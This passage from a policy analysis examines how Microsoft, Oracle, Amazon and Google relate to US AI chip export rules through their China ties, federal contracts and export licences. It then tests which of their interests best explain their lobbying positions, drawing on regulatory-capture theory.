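The November 2026 rule treats the four companies more alike, because all have American parent companies and can qualify for the same exemption in Malaysia. A project such as Stargate UAE is harder to classify, because several companies are involved and the company that owns the chips may not be the one that rents them out.

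### Cloud regions inside China

Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services inside China through local companies, because Chinese law has long kept foreign companies from holding the telecommunications licences they would need to sell them directly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has two data-centre regions there. Beijing Sinnet Technology operates the one in Beijing, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology operates the one in Ningxia, in the north-west. In 2017, Amazon sold Sinnet some of the physical equipment for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $300 million. The Chinese company 21Vianet has operated Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in China since 2014.

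Customers need separate accounts for these services, so a bank in Shanghai cannot use its 21Vianet account to rent a chip in Virginia. The Chinese regions are also not connected to the companies' other clouds in the usual way.

Google has no cloud region in mainland China. Bloomberg reported in July 2020 that Google had dropped a project, called Isolated Region, to offer a cloud service there through a local partner. Oracle is not known to have a public cloud region in mainland China either.

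Smith told a congressional committee in June 2024 that China provided about 1.5% of Microsoft's revenue, which would have been around $3.7 billion that year. That share covers all of Microsoft's products, including Windows and Office as well as the cloud. Amazon and Alphabet do not give separate figures for China in their annual reports, so the same calculation is not possible for them.

Most of the new proposals concern chips in other countries that Chinese companies can use over the internet, rather than chips in the Chinese regions. American export controls already restricted the supply of advanced chips to data centres in China, whoever ran them. Amazon and Microsoft could still lose their Chinese regions, because the Chinese government could punish them for an American law that it disliked. In February 2025, it announced an antitrust investigation of Google, which had little business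 in China, within minutes of new American tariffs taking effect.

### Chinese customers elsewhere

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese organisations were renting advanced American chips through the cloud. It reviewed more than 50 tender documents that Chinese organisations had published over the previous year, and found that at least 11 of the organisations had sought access to restricted American technology this way. Four of them named AWS as the provider, though they dealt with it through Chinese intermediaries.

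Shenzhen University, for example, had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. Even at a low price of $2 per chip per hour, that would pay for ten chips for about two months. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would take thousands of times as much computing. AWS said it complied with American law, and it probably did, because BIS did not treat renting out computing power as an export.

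The tenders are good evidence that such rentals took place, but they don't show how common the rentals were. Chinese universities and state institutes often have to publish what they buy, a requirement that doesn't apply to private companies, which could afford far more chips. AWS may also have known only the intermediary that opened the account. Under the KYC rule that the Commerce Department had proposed seven months earlier, AWS would have had to make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers.

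The best-known private customer is ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. A rule on where chips can be sent would not affect such an arrangement, because the chips stay in the country, but a licence requirement for remote access could end it.

It is unclear how much ByteDance paid Oracle for these chips, or whether it kept renting them after 2024. ByteDance was also expected to be a very large user of data centres in Malaysia, where Oracle was planning to expand, but it is unclear how much of Oracle's capacity there was meant for ByteDance.

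Microsoft also had ByteDance as a customer, through TikTok. The Information reported in July 2024 that, as of that March, TikTok had been paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for access to OpenAI's models. TikTok bought access to finished models rather than raw computing power, so a rule limited to IaaS might not have covered the arrangement. The Diffusion Rule would generally have allowed it too, since an approved provider could let Chinese companies run finished models on its chips.

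Google has not been shown to have a comparable large Chinese customer. It may have one that no journalist has identified, since it sells the same kinds of service in many of the same places.

The three reports cover only 2024, and two of them concern ByteDance or its subsidiary by name. A provider may have cancelled contracts or moved customers to less advanced chips since BIS issued its remote access rule in November 2026, and it would have no duty to announce either.

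### TikTok and other links to China

In June 2022, TikTok said it was sending all its American users' traffic to Oracle's cloud, as part of an effort to convince the US government that their data was safe. After Congress passed a law in 2024 that would ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, Oracle warned in its annual report that losing TikTok's business could hurt its revenue and profits.

Oracle has since become a part-owner of TikTok's American business. A deal that closed in January 2026 moved the business into a joint venture, in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. Oracle also stores the data and checks the venture's security.

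The joint venture has mostly non-Chinese owners and runs a video app in the United States, so Oracle's business with it might not count as serving a Chinese customer under a rule on remote access. Renting computing power to ByteDance for its own AI work probably would, so the rule could end the rentals reported in 2024 if they continue.

Amazon's main ties to China are in retail. Amazon warns in its annual reports that Chinese sellers account for a significant part of its revenue from third-party sales and advertising, and that it gets many of its goods and components from Chinese suppliers. Google sells advertising to Chinese companies that want customers abroad. None of the proposed chip rules would restrict these businesses, though Chinese retaliation might.

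### Federal contracts

All four companies sell cloud services to the US military under the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), a contract that the Pentagon awarded them in December 2022 and that could run until 2028. Each part of the military can choose among the four when it needs computing. The Pentagon guaranteed each company only $100,000 and set a combined limit of $9 billion.

The $9 billion limit is small compared with the companies' other business. AWS now takes in that much in about 18 days, and Oracle's infrastructure business does so in nearly four months. An equal share would therefore matter more to Oracle, but no company was promised one.

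The Pentagon had first tried to give the whole job to one company. Microsoft won that earlier contract, JEDI, in 2019, and Amazon and Oracle went to court over it. Google had already withdrawn from the competition, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and decided to use several providers. In 2020, the CIA had also picked all four companies, together with IBM, for its own cloud contract.

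All four companies also have services authorised under FedRAMP High, the standard on which many of the Diffusion Rule's security requirements were based. They had therefore already paid to comply with that standard in at least some American data centres, but they would have had to extend their compliance to foreign sites that served ordinary businesses.

Government work can also make a company's staff in China a liability. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft had engineers in China helping to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the expertise to tell whether a command was harmful. Within days of the report, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work. No chip rule would have prevented the practice, because it involved access to systems rather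 than chips.

### Export licences for particular projects

Microsoft has published the most about its export licences. Smith wrote in his November 2025 post on the UAE that the Biden administration had let the company build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips there. The A100 is the generation before the H100. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved licences for much newer chips, equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

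By the Diffusion Rule's measure of computing power, an A100 has a little under a third of the power of an H100. If Microsoft's conversion was similar, its permission for 81,900 A100-equivalents covered about 26,000 H100-equivalents. To put that many in the UAE under the 7% limit, a company would have needed about 370,000 worldwide, and Microsoft almost certainly had them. The licence requirement was therefore a greater obstacle to Microsoft in the UAE than the 7% limit would have been.

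Smith said the licences came with strict cybersecurity and national security conditions. Microsoft planned to use the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own. Its approved projects in the UAE resemble the trusted, licensed data centres abroad that he described to senators in 2023.

The other three have said less about licences in their own names, and it is unclear how many they hold. In November 2025, the Commerce Department also authorised Amazon's partner in Riyadh, Humain, and Oracle's partner in Abu Dhabi, G42, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

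A licence shows that a company wanted to build something and accepted the government's conditions for it. It also gives the company a reason to stay on good terms with the department that will decide on its next one. BIS does not routinely publish the licences it grants or refuses, so outsiders cannot compare Microsoft's success in getting them with that of the other three companies.

### The four companies side by side

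The figures below are the latest known and come from company accounts, announced plans and press reports. The revenue figures are much more reliable than the one on Chinese customers.

| | Microsoft | Oracle | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, latest quarter of 2026 | $33.2 billion (Azure) | $7.4 billion (infrastructure only) | $46 billion (AWS) | $30.7 billion (includes office software) |
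| Contracts with large AI developers, November 2026 | About $300 billion, mostly OpenAI | About $300 billion, all OpenAI | $248 billion, OpenAI and Anthropic | At least $121.3 billion, Anthropic |
| Own AI chips | Maia | None | Trainium | TPU |
| Investment announced in Malaysia, 2024 | $2.2 billion | More than $6.5 billion | $6.2 billion by 2038 | $2 billion |
| Large projects in the Gulf | $15.2 billion in the UAE, 2023 to 2029 | Stargate UAE, with G42 and OpenAI | Up to 150,000 chips in Riyadh, with Humain | $10 billion Saudi partnership |
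| Cloud regions in mainland China | Yes, through 21Vianet | None known | Two, through Sinnet and Western Cloud Data | None |
| Chinese customers elsewhere, as reported in 2024 | TikTok, for OpenAI's models | ByteDance, for Nvidia chips | Universities and institutes, through intermediaries | Not established |
| Other ties to China | About 1.5% of revenue in 2024, including the cloud | 15% of TikTok's American joint venture | Chinese sellers and suppliers | Advertising by Chinese companies |
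| Pentagon's JWCC contract, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Services with FedRAMP High authorisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Export licences for its own projects | UAE, equivalent of 81,900 A100s by September 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

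## How well the companies' interests explain their positions

People usually explain a cloud company's view of an AI rule by its business model, its exposure to China or its government contracts. Examples that fit each explanation are easy to find. A better test is to use each one to predict what all four companies would say about the same rules, and count how often the predictions are right.

At least two of the four companies have taken a known position on each of four proposals: the operating licences Microsoft proposed in 2023, the know-your-customer (KYC) rule of 2024, the AI Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act. Ten of the 16 possible positions are known. Testing whether the companies' interests predict these positions is generous to that explanation, because anyone who makes the predictions now already knows the answers.

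### What each explanation predicts

If the companies' business models explain their positions, each company should support rules that bring it chips or customers and oppose rules that limit what it can sell. All four sell computing power abroad, so all should have objected to the KYC rule and the Diffusion Rule. All four also use Nvidia's chips, so they should have supported the GAIN AI Act, especially Oracle, which has no AI chip of its own. An operating licence would cost large and small providers about the same, so the three largest companies should have supported licences and Oracle should have opposed them.

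If exposure to China matters most, a company would oppose rules that could drive away Chinese customers or provoke Beijing. Amazon and Microsoft have cloud regions in China, and Oracle reportedly rented chips to ByteDance, so all three would oppose the KYC rule, the Diffusion Rule and the GAIN AI Act. Google, which has the least Chinese cloud business to lose, would accept them. This explanation doesn't predict the companies' positions on operating licences, which were not aimed at China.

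A company that sells to the Pentagon should support rules that the government or Congress presents as necessary for national security, or at least not oppose them publicly. It should also accept strict security standards easily, because it already meets them. All four companies hold the same Pentagon cloud contract, so explaining their positions by their Pentagon sales predicts that all four will support every such rule.

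In the table, a request to remove or weaken part of a rule counts as opposition. Where a company's position is unknown, the table gives the prediction without marking it right or wrong.

| Rule | Company | Known position | Business model | Exposure to China | Government contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating licences, 2023 | Microsoft | In favour | Support: hit | No prediction | Support: hit |
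| | Google | Preferred existing regulators | Support: miss | No prediction | Support: miss |
| | Amazon | No evidence | Support | No prediction | Support |
| | Oracle | No evidence | Oppose | No prediction | Support |
| KYC rule, 2024 | Microsoft | Wanted less data collection | Oppose: hit | Oppose: hit | Support: miss |
| | Amazon | Said it would not work | Oppose: hit | Oppose: hit | Support: miss |
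| | Google | No evidence | Oppose | Accept | Support |
| | Oracle | No evidence | Oppose | Oppose | Support |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Microsoft | Against the limits, for the security standards | Oppose: hit | Oppose: hit | Support: miss |
| | Oracle | Against the whole rule | Oppose: hit | Oppose: hit | Support: miss |
| | Amazon | Against limits on allies | Oppose: hit | Oppose: hit | Support: miss |
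| | Google | Critical of the burden | Oppose: hit | Accept: miss | Support: miss |
| GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Microsoft | In favour | Support: hit | Oppose: miss | Support: hit |
| | Amazon | Reportedly in favour | Support: hit | Oppose: miss | Support: hit |
| | Google | Took no position | Support | Accept | Support |
| | Oracle | No evidence | Support | Oppose | Support |

The companies' business models correctly predict nine of the ten known positions. Exposure to China predicts five correctly and three incorrectly, and government contracts predict three correctly and seven incorrectly.

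The score for business model mostly shows that companies dislike being regulated. Guessing that a company opposes rules that bind it and supports rules that bind others also gets nine out of ten, without using any facts about the individual companies. The one position this guess misses is Microsoft's support for operating licences.

Business model better predicts how strongly each company objected. In January 2025, analysts thought the Diffusion Rule's 7% limit would hurt Oracle most and leave Microsoft no room to expand in Malaysia. They expected no such trouble for Amazon or Google. Oracle then criticised the rule most fiercely and at greatest length, Microsoft came second, and the other two said little. If the order had been random, there would have been a one-in-twelve chance of Oracle coming first and Microsoft second. That is decent evidence that business model mattered, though executives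 at Microsoft and Oracle may simply have been keener to write blog posts.

### Where the explanations go wrong

A contract that all four companies hold cannot by itself explain why they disagree. If the contract mattered most to Oracle, which has the smallest cloud business, we would expect Oracle to have been the most polite about the Diffusion Rule, but it was the rudest. Oracle and Microsoft had both put services through FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard, yet Oracle thought the standard unworkable for commercial data centres abroad, while Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security requirements.

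Business models do not explain why Microsoft and Google disagreed about operating licences. In 2023, both ran huge clouds and had large stakes in closed AI models that would probably have needed a licence, but Microsoft asked for a licensing agency and Google argued against one. Microsoft depended on a partner, OpenAI, for its best models while Google built its own, but it is hard to see why that would lead them to disagree about licensing.

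The China explanation fits least well with the GAIN AI Act, a bill to limit chip sales to China. Amazon and Microsoft backed it, even though they are the two companies with partner-run cloud regions there. The evidence for Amazon's support is second-hand, and Reuters could not immediately verify the newspaper report behind it. *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, by Bloomberg reporters in Transport Topics, later described both companies as supporters, but it may rely on the same report.

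Their support makes sense because the bill would have cost them little in their Chinese regions, where American controls already kept out the best chips. It would mainly have hurt Chinese cloud companies that compete with Amazon and Microsoft elsewhere. A ban on renting chips to Chinese customers would be a much better test of whether exposure to China affects the companies' positions, because it would cost them money directly. The AI Overwatch Act and the Remote Access Security Act both deal with such rentals, but none of the four companies has a known position on either.

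Business model may explain the companies' support for the GAIN AI Act less well than it appears to, because earlier delivery of chips is worth little to a company that lacks the space or power to use them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes two earnings calls from October 2025, about two weeks before the report on the companies' support. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the bottleneck was perhaps power, although it might later move to chips. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said the company had been short of space or power rather than chips.

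The bill's licence exemption for "trusted entities" may therefore have mattered more. investingLive (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured this clause. It would clearly benefit Microsoft, which had needed licences for its chips in the United Arab Emirates. But Jassy had also said that chips might become the bottleneck, and a company that plans years ahead could want priority for chips before it needs them.

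### Why a company might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains the regulation it is under, and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Companies often want the government to keep out new competitors. Stigler's examples included the American aviation regulator, which had not let any new major airline start since its creation in 1938.

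Many people now call this "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article.

A company can also gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, as Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose that every cloud provider rents out chips at $2 an hour. A new security standard adds 1 cent an hour to a large provider's costs and 20 cents to its small competitors' costs. The small providers offer fewer chips, so the market price rises to $2.08. The large provider earns an extra 7 cents an hour on each chip, or about $61 million a year on 100,000 chips.

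The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the large company's average cost does. It works best when customers have few alternatives and so keep buying at the higher price. Unlike a price war, it doesn't require the large company to lose money first or to drive anyone out of business.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) argues that a rule is most likely to succeed politically when some of its supporters give a public reason for it and others have money at stake. Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same laws because the bars were their competition.

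Yandle had worked for the government and thought that regulators had interests of their own. They like simple rules that apply to everyone, because such rules require fewer decisions that could be mistakes and are easier to enforce.

### Did the Diffusion Rule favour the largest clouds?

Patel and colleagues, the SemiAnalysis writers who accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of regulatory capture, had good evidence that the three companies would benefit from the rule. They also wrote that the rule was clearly designed to give those companies an advantage over foreign providers. Ken Glueck of Oracle reported something similar about the government's intentions. He said officials who supported the rule described it as protecting America's largest cloud companies from global competition, and he rejected that protection, saying "we don't need a ride".

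The companies also had a chance to influence the text. Export Compliance Daily reported that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said agencies had met several times over eight months and taken private-sector input into account. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry. These statements contradict Oracle's complaint that there was no consultation, unless officials consulted other companies but not Oracle. It is not known which companies they met or what those companies asked for.

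But Microsoft, Amazon and Google all criticised the rule within two months of its publication, which would be odd if they had written it. They may have wanted even better terms, or the final version may have disappointed them. The law firm Steptoe reported that most critics thought the rule's treatment of Tier Two countries undermined the largest American cloud providers by pushing customers towards China. The companies could have gained on smaller competitors and still have lost sales overall. Raising rivals' costs doesn't benefit a large provider if the rule takes away more of its own customers than of theirs.

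Stigler's article contains another reason for doubt. He observed that small firms usually get more than their share when the government divides something up, because they have political influence too. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8%.

The Diffusion Rule gave every approved company the same 7% limit. If BIS had favoured small providers as the oil quotas did, Tilden, the invented company with 200,000 chips, could have had a limit of 21%. It could then have put 42,000 chips in Malaysia, enough for the 40,000 it wanted. Perhaps small cloud providers had too little influence to get such terms. Or perhaps nobody bargained over the percentages, and BIS chose one number for everyone because it was simple, as Yandle would have expected. The rule did make some allowance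 for small buyers, since it exempted small orders.

### A rule can help a company and still be good policy

The Diffusion Rule could still be a good rule even if the largest clouds gained from it. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, made the same general point about regulation in a ProMarket article on Stigler's theory. A carmaker that already fits a safety device may want the government to require it so that competitors can't undercut the company by leaving it out, but the requirement may still save enough lives to be worth the cost. Sunstein thought Stigler had noticed something real but was wrong to treat it as the general rule. As a counterexample, he cited rear-view cameras, which the government required in new cars in 2014 despite strong opposition from carmakers.

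The economist Sam Peltzman takes a position between the two. He accepts that rules on new medicines or banks may make people safer overall, but points out that large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones (Conversable Economist, 2022). The American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close.

The rule put small clouds at a disadvantage that was partly avoidable, which is a fair criticism regardless of who lobbied for the rule. For example, BIS could have let an approved provider place either 7% of its chips or 50,000 chips in a country, whichever was more. Tilden could then have built its site under the same guards, audits and customer checks as a larger provider. This change would have done little to increase smuggling, though more computing power might have moved abroad. BIS offered something close to this through separate approvals for single countries,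 but these took more work.

### The same charge against the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act seems to fit Yandle's story better than the Diffusion Rule does. Its supporters gave public reasons for it, such as ending shortages and helping American innovation. The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* pointed out that the law would also give companies like Amazon and Microsoft priority access to chips. We also know that Microsoft wanted the Act, but nobody has shown that it wanted the Diffusion Rule.

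Still, the bill's main provision did not favour large American clouds over small ones. Brookings explains that a seller would have had to give public notice of a planned sale to a country of concern, and "United States persons" could then have bought the chips instead. Tilden would have had the same right as a company five times its size. Chinese buyers would have lost out, and so would sellers, mainly Nvidia. The exemption for trusted entities could have favoured the largest clouds, but only if its conditions had excluded smaller ones.

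Critics had other objections. The bill would have required sellers to certify that they had no backlog of American orders and couldn't reasonably foresee the sale causing one within 12 months, and Brookings thought officials could easily second-guess that promise afterwards. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* compared the bill to the Diffusion Rule and objected that it would even cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Amazon and Microsoft donate to Brookings, but it still criticized a bill they reportedly supported.

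The bill's failure counts against the view that the largest cloud companies get the rules they want. It is consistent with Stigler's theory, because Nvidia also belongs to the industry and wanted the bill to fail. But then the theory doesn't predict which company will win. Sunstein raised the same difficulty when he asked what "the industry" meant.

### What studies of AI lobbying have found

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to test the idea of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator by supplying more technical material than anyone else can.

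The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed very short ones, mass mailings and files they couldn't read, which left 2,664. An AI model then picked out the sources each comment cited. In a test on documents the researchers had marked by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the form of the citation. The researchers sorted the sources into types, such as research articles and legal citations, and the commenters into groups, such as businesses, universities and government bodies.

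Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, after adjusting for comment length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. All groups cited their own work, but a small cluster of organisations produced over half of these self-citations. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture.

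The study measured what commenters cited, not whether they changed anything. It included only proposals that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. It covered little of the other ways a company can try to shape a rule, such as meeting officials, funding research or working through an association. Its result fits the cloud companies' comments on the KYC rule, which relied heavily on predictions about how customers and hackers would behave.

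Earlier research on federal rules in general is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yackee and others finding that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Love, who studied 854 rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Carpenter, whom they also cite, warns that a rule is not captured just because it matches what one group wanted.

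Nobody appears to have published a study that compares these four companies' lobbying on chip rules.

### Other explanations

Microsoft's business does not easily explain why its tone on the Diffusion Rule changed between mid-January and late February 2025, because its customers, chips and data centres stayed much the same. GZERO Media (2025) reported in late January that Brad Smith was still speaking at Davos of agreements between countries and safeguards against improper use of chips. A new US president took office during the same period.

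A company can change its arguments for a new audience without changing its aims. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House office that reviews regulations, applied Yandle's theory to her own career in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). She found that which public-interest arguments succeed can vary dramatically between administrations. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft suited its arguments to its readers by presenting the limits as a threat to two of Trump's priorities, AI leadership and a smaller trade deficit. In his May testimony, Smith praised at least four of Trump's executive orders while asking for the same changes to the rule.

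But Smith did not raise the issue only to please Trump. In July 2026, after the Trump administration had blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model and was itself the government he needed to persuade, Smith was still saying that foreigners would not buy American technology without "certainty of supply" (Fortune, 2026). The new audience probably explains the timing of his first criticism better than his reasons for disliking the limits.

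Oracle's timing is also somewhat suspicious. Glueck published his first attack on 19 December 2024, about six weeks after Trump won the election, when he could reasonably hope that the next administration would drop the rule. However, he was responding to a recent leak and could hardly have criticised the draft much earlier.

Keeping good relations with the administration is different from choosing arguments it will like. Because Microsoft needs export licences, one would expect it to be cautious, yet by November 2025, two months after receiving licences for the United Arab Emirates, it publicly supported the GAIN AI Act. Trump had not yet taken a position on the bill, according to Reuters, so Microsoft was probably taking a smaller risk than it would have after the White House sided with Nvidia.

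Executives may also believe what they say. Smith argued for trusted, well-guarded data centres in 2023, at Davos in 2025 and in his posts on the Diffusion Rule and the Emirates. Glueck thought the government should regulate technology lightly, and credited that approach with half a century of American success. Such beliefs would explain why Microsoft and Oracle disagreed about security standards that both had already met at home. These beliefs are hard to separate from the companies' interests, though, because a company would probably not let an executive keep writing its policy posts if his beliefs cost it a lot of money.

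The wording of each rule explains several positions that otherwise look inconsistent. Microsoft's views on customer checks and chip limits depended on which customers and countries a rule covered, and Oracle's views on controls depended on whether they covered frontier models or ordinary business software. Predicting a company's position therefore often requires reading the clauses to see which customers and sites it might lose. But the clauses show only what a company has at stake, and they do not explain why Google and Microsoft disagreed over operating licences.

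### What four companies cannot settle

Stigler tested part of his theory on the weight limits that 48 American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. He found that states allowed heavier trucks where more farms used trucks, where trucks competed less with railways and where roads were better. With 48 states, he could estimate the effect of each factor while allowing for the other two.

Four cloud companies are too few to establish which interests explain their positions. Oracle is the smallest of the four, has no AI chip of its own, had the most ambitious plans in Malaysia for its size and reportedly rented chips to ByteDance. Any of these facts could explain why it fought the Diffusion Rule hardest, and comparing the companies can't show which one mattered because no other company shares only some of them. A company's responses to different rules are not independent evidence either, because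 a company that has publicly attacked one set of limits will probably avoid praising the next.

There is also too little evidence on the newer bills. Each of the four companies could have a position on the Remote Access Security, Cloud Security, Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts, but none of these 20 possible positions is known. If companies speak only when they care a great deal or have something popular to say, the ten known positions may not be typical of what the four think.

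Oracle's position on the GAIN AI Act and Google's on the KYC rule are both missing, and either would help show whether business model or exposure to China better explains the companies' positions. Oracle would be expected to support the act because of its business model but oppose it because of its exposure to China. The two explanations also lead to different predictions about whether Google objected to the KYC rule. A letter from Oracle to the Senate or a 2024 filing from Google would therefore be useful evidence, whereas another complaint from Amazon about limits on American allies would fit both explanations.
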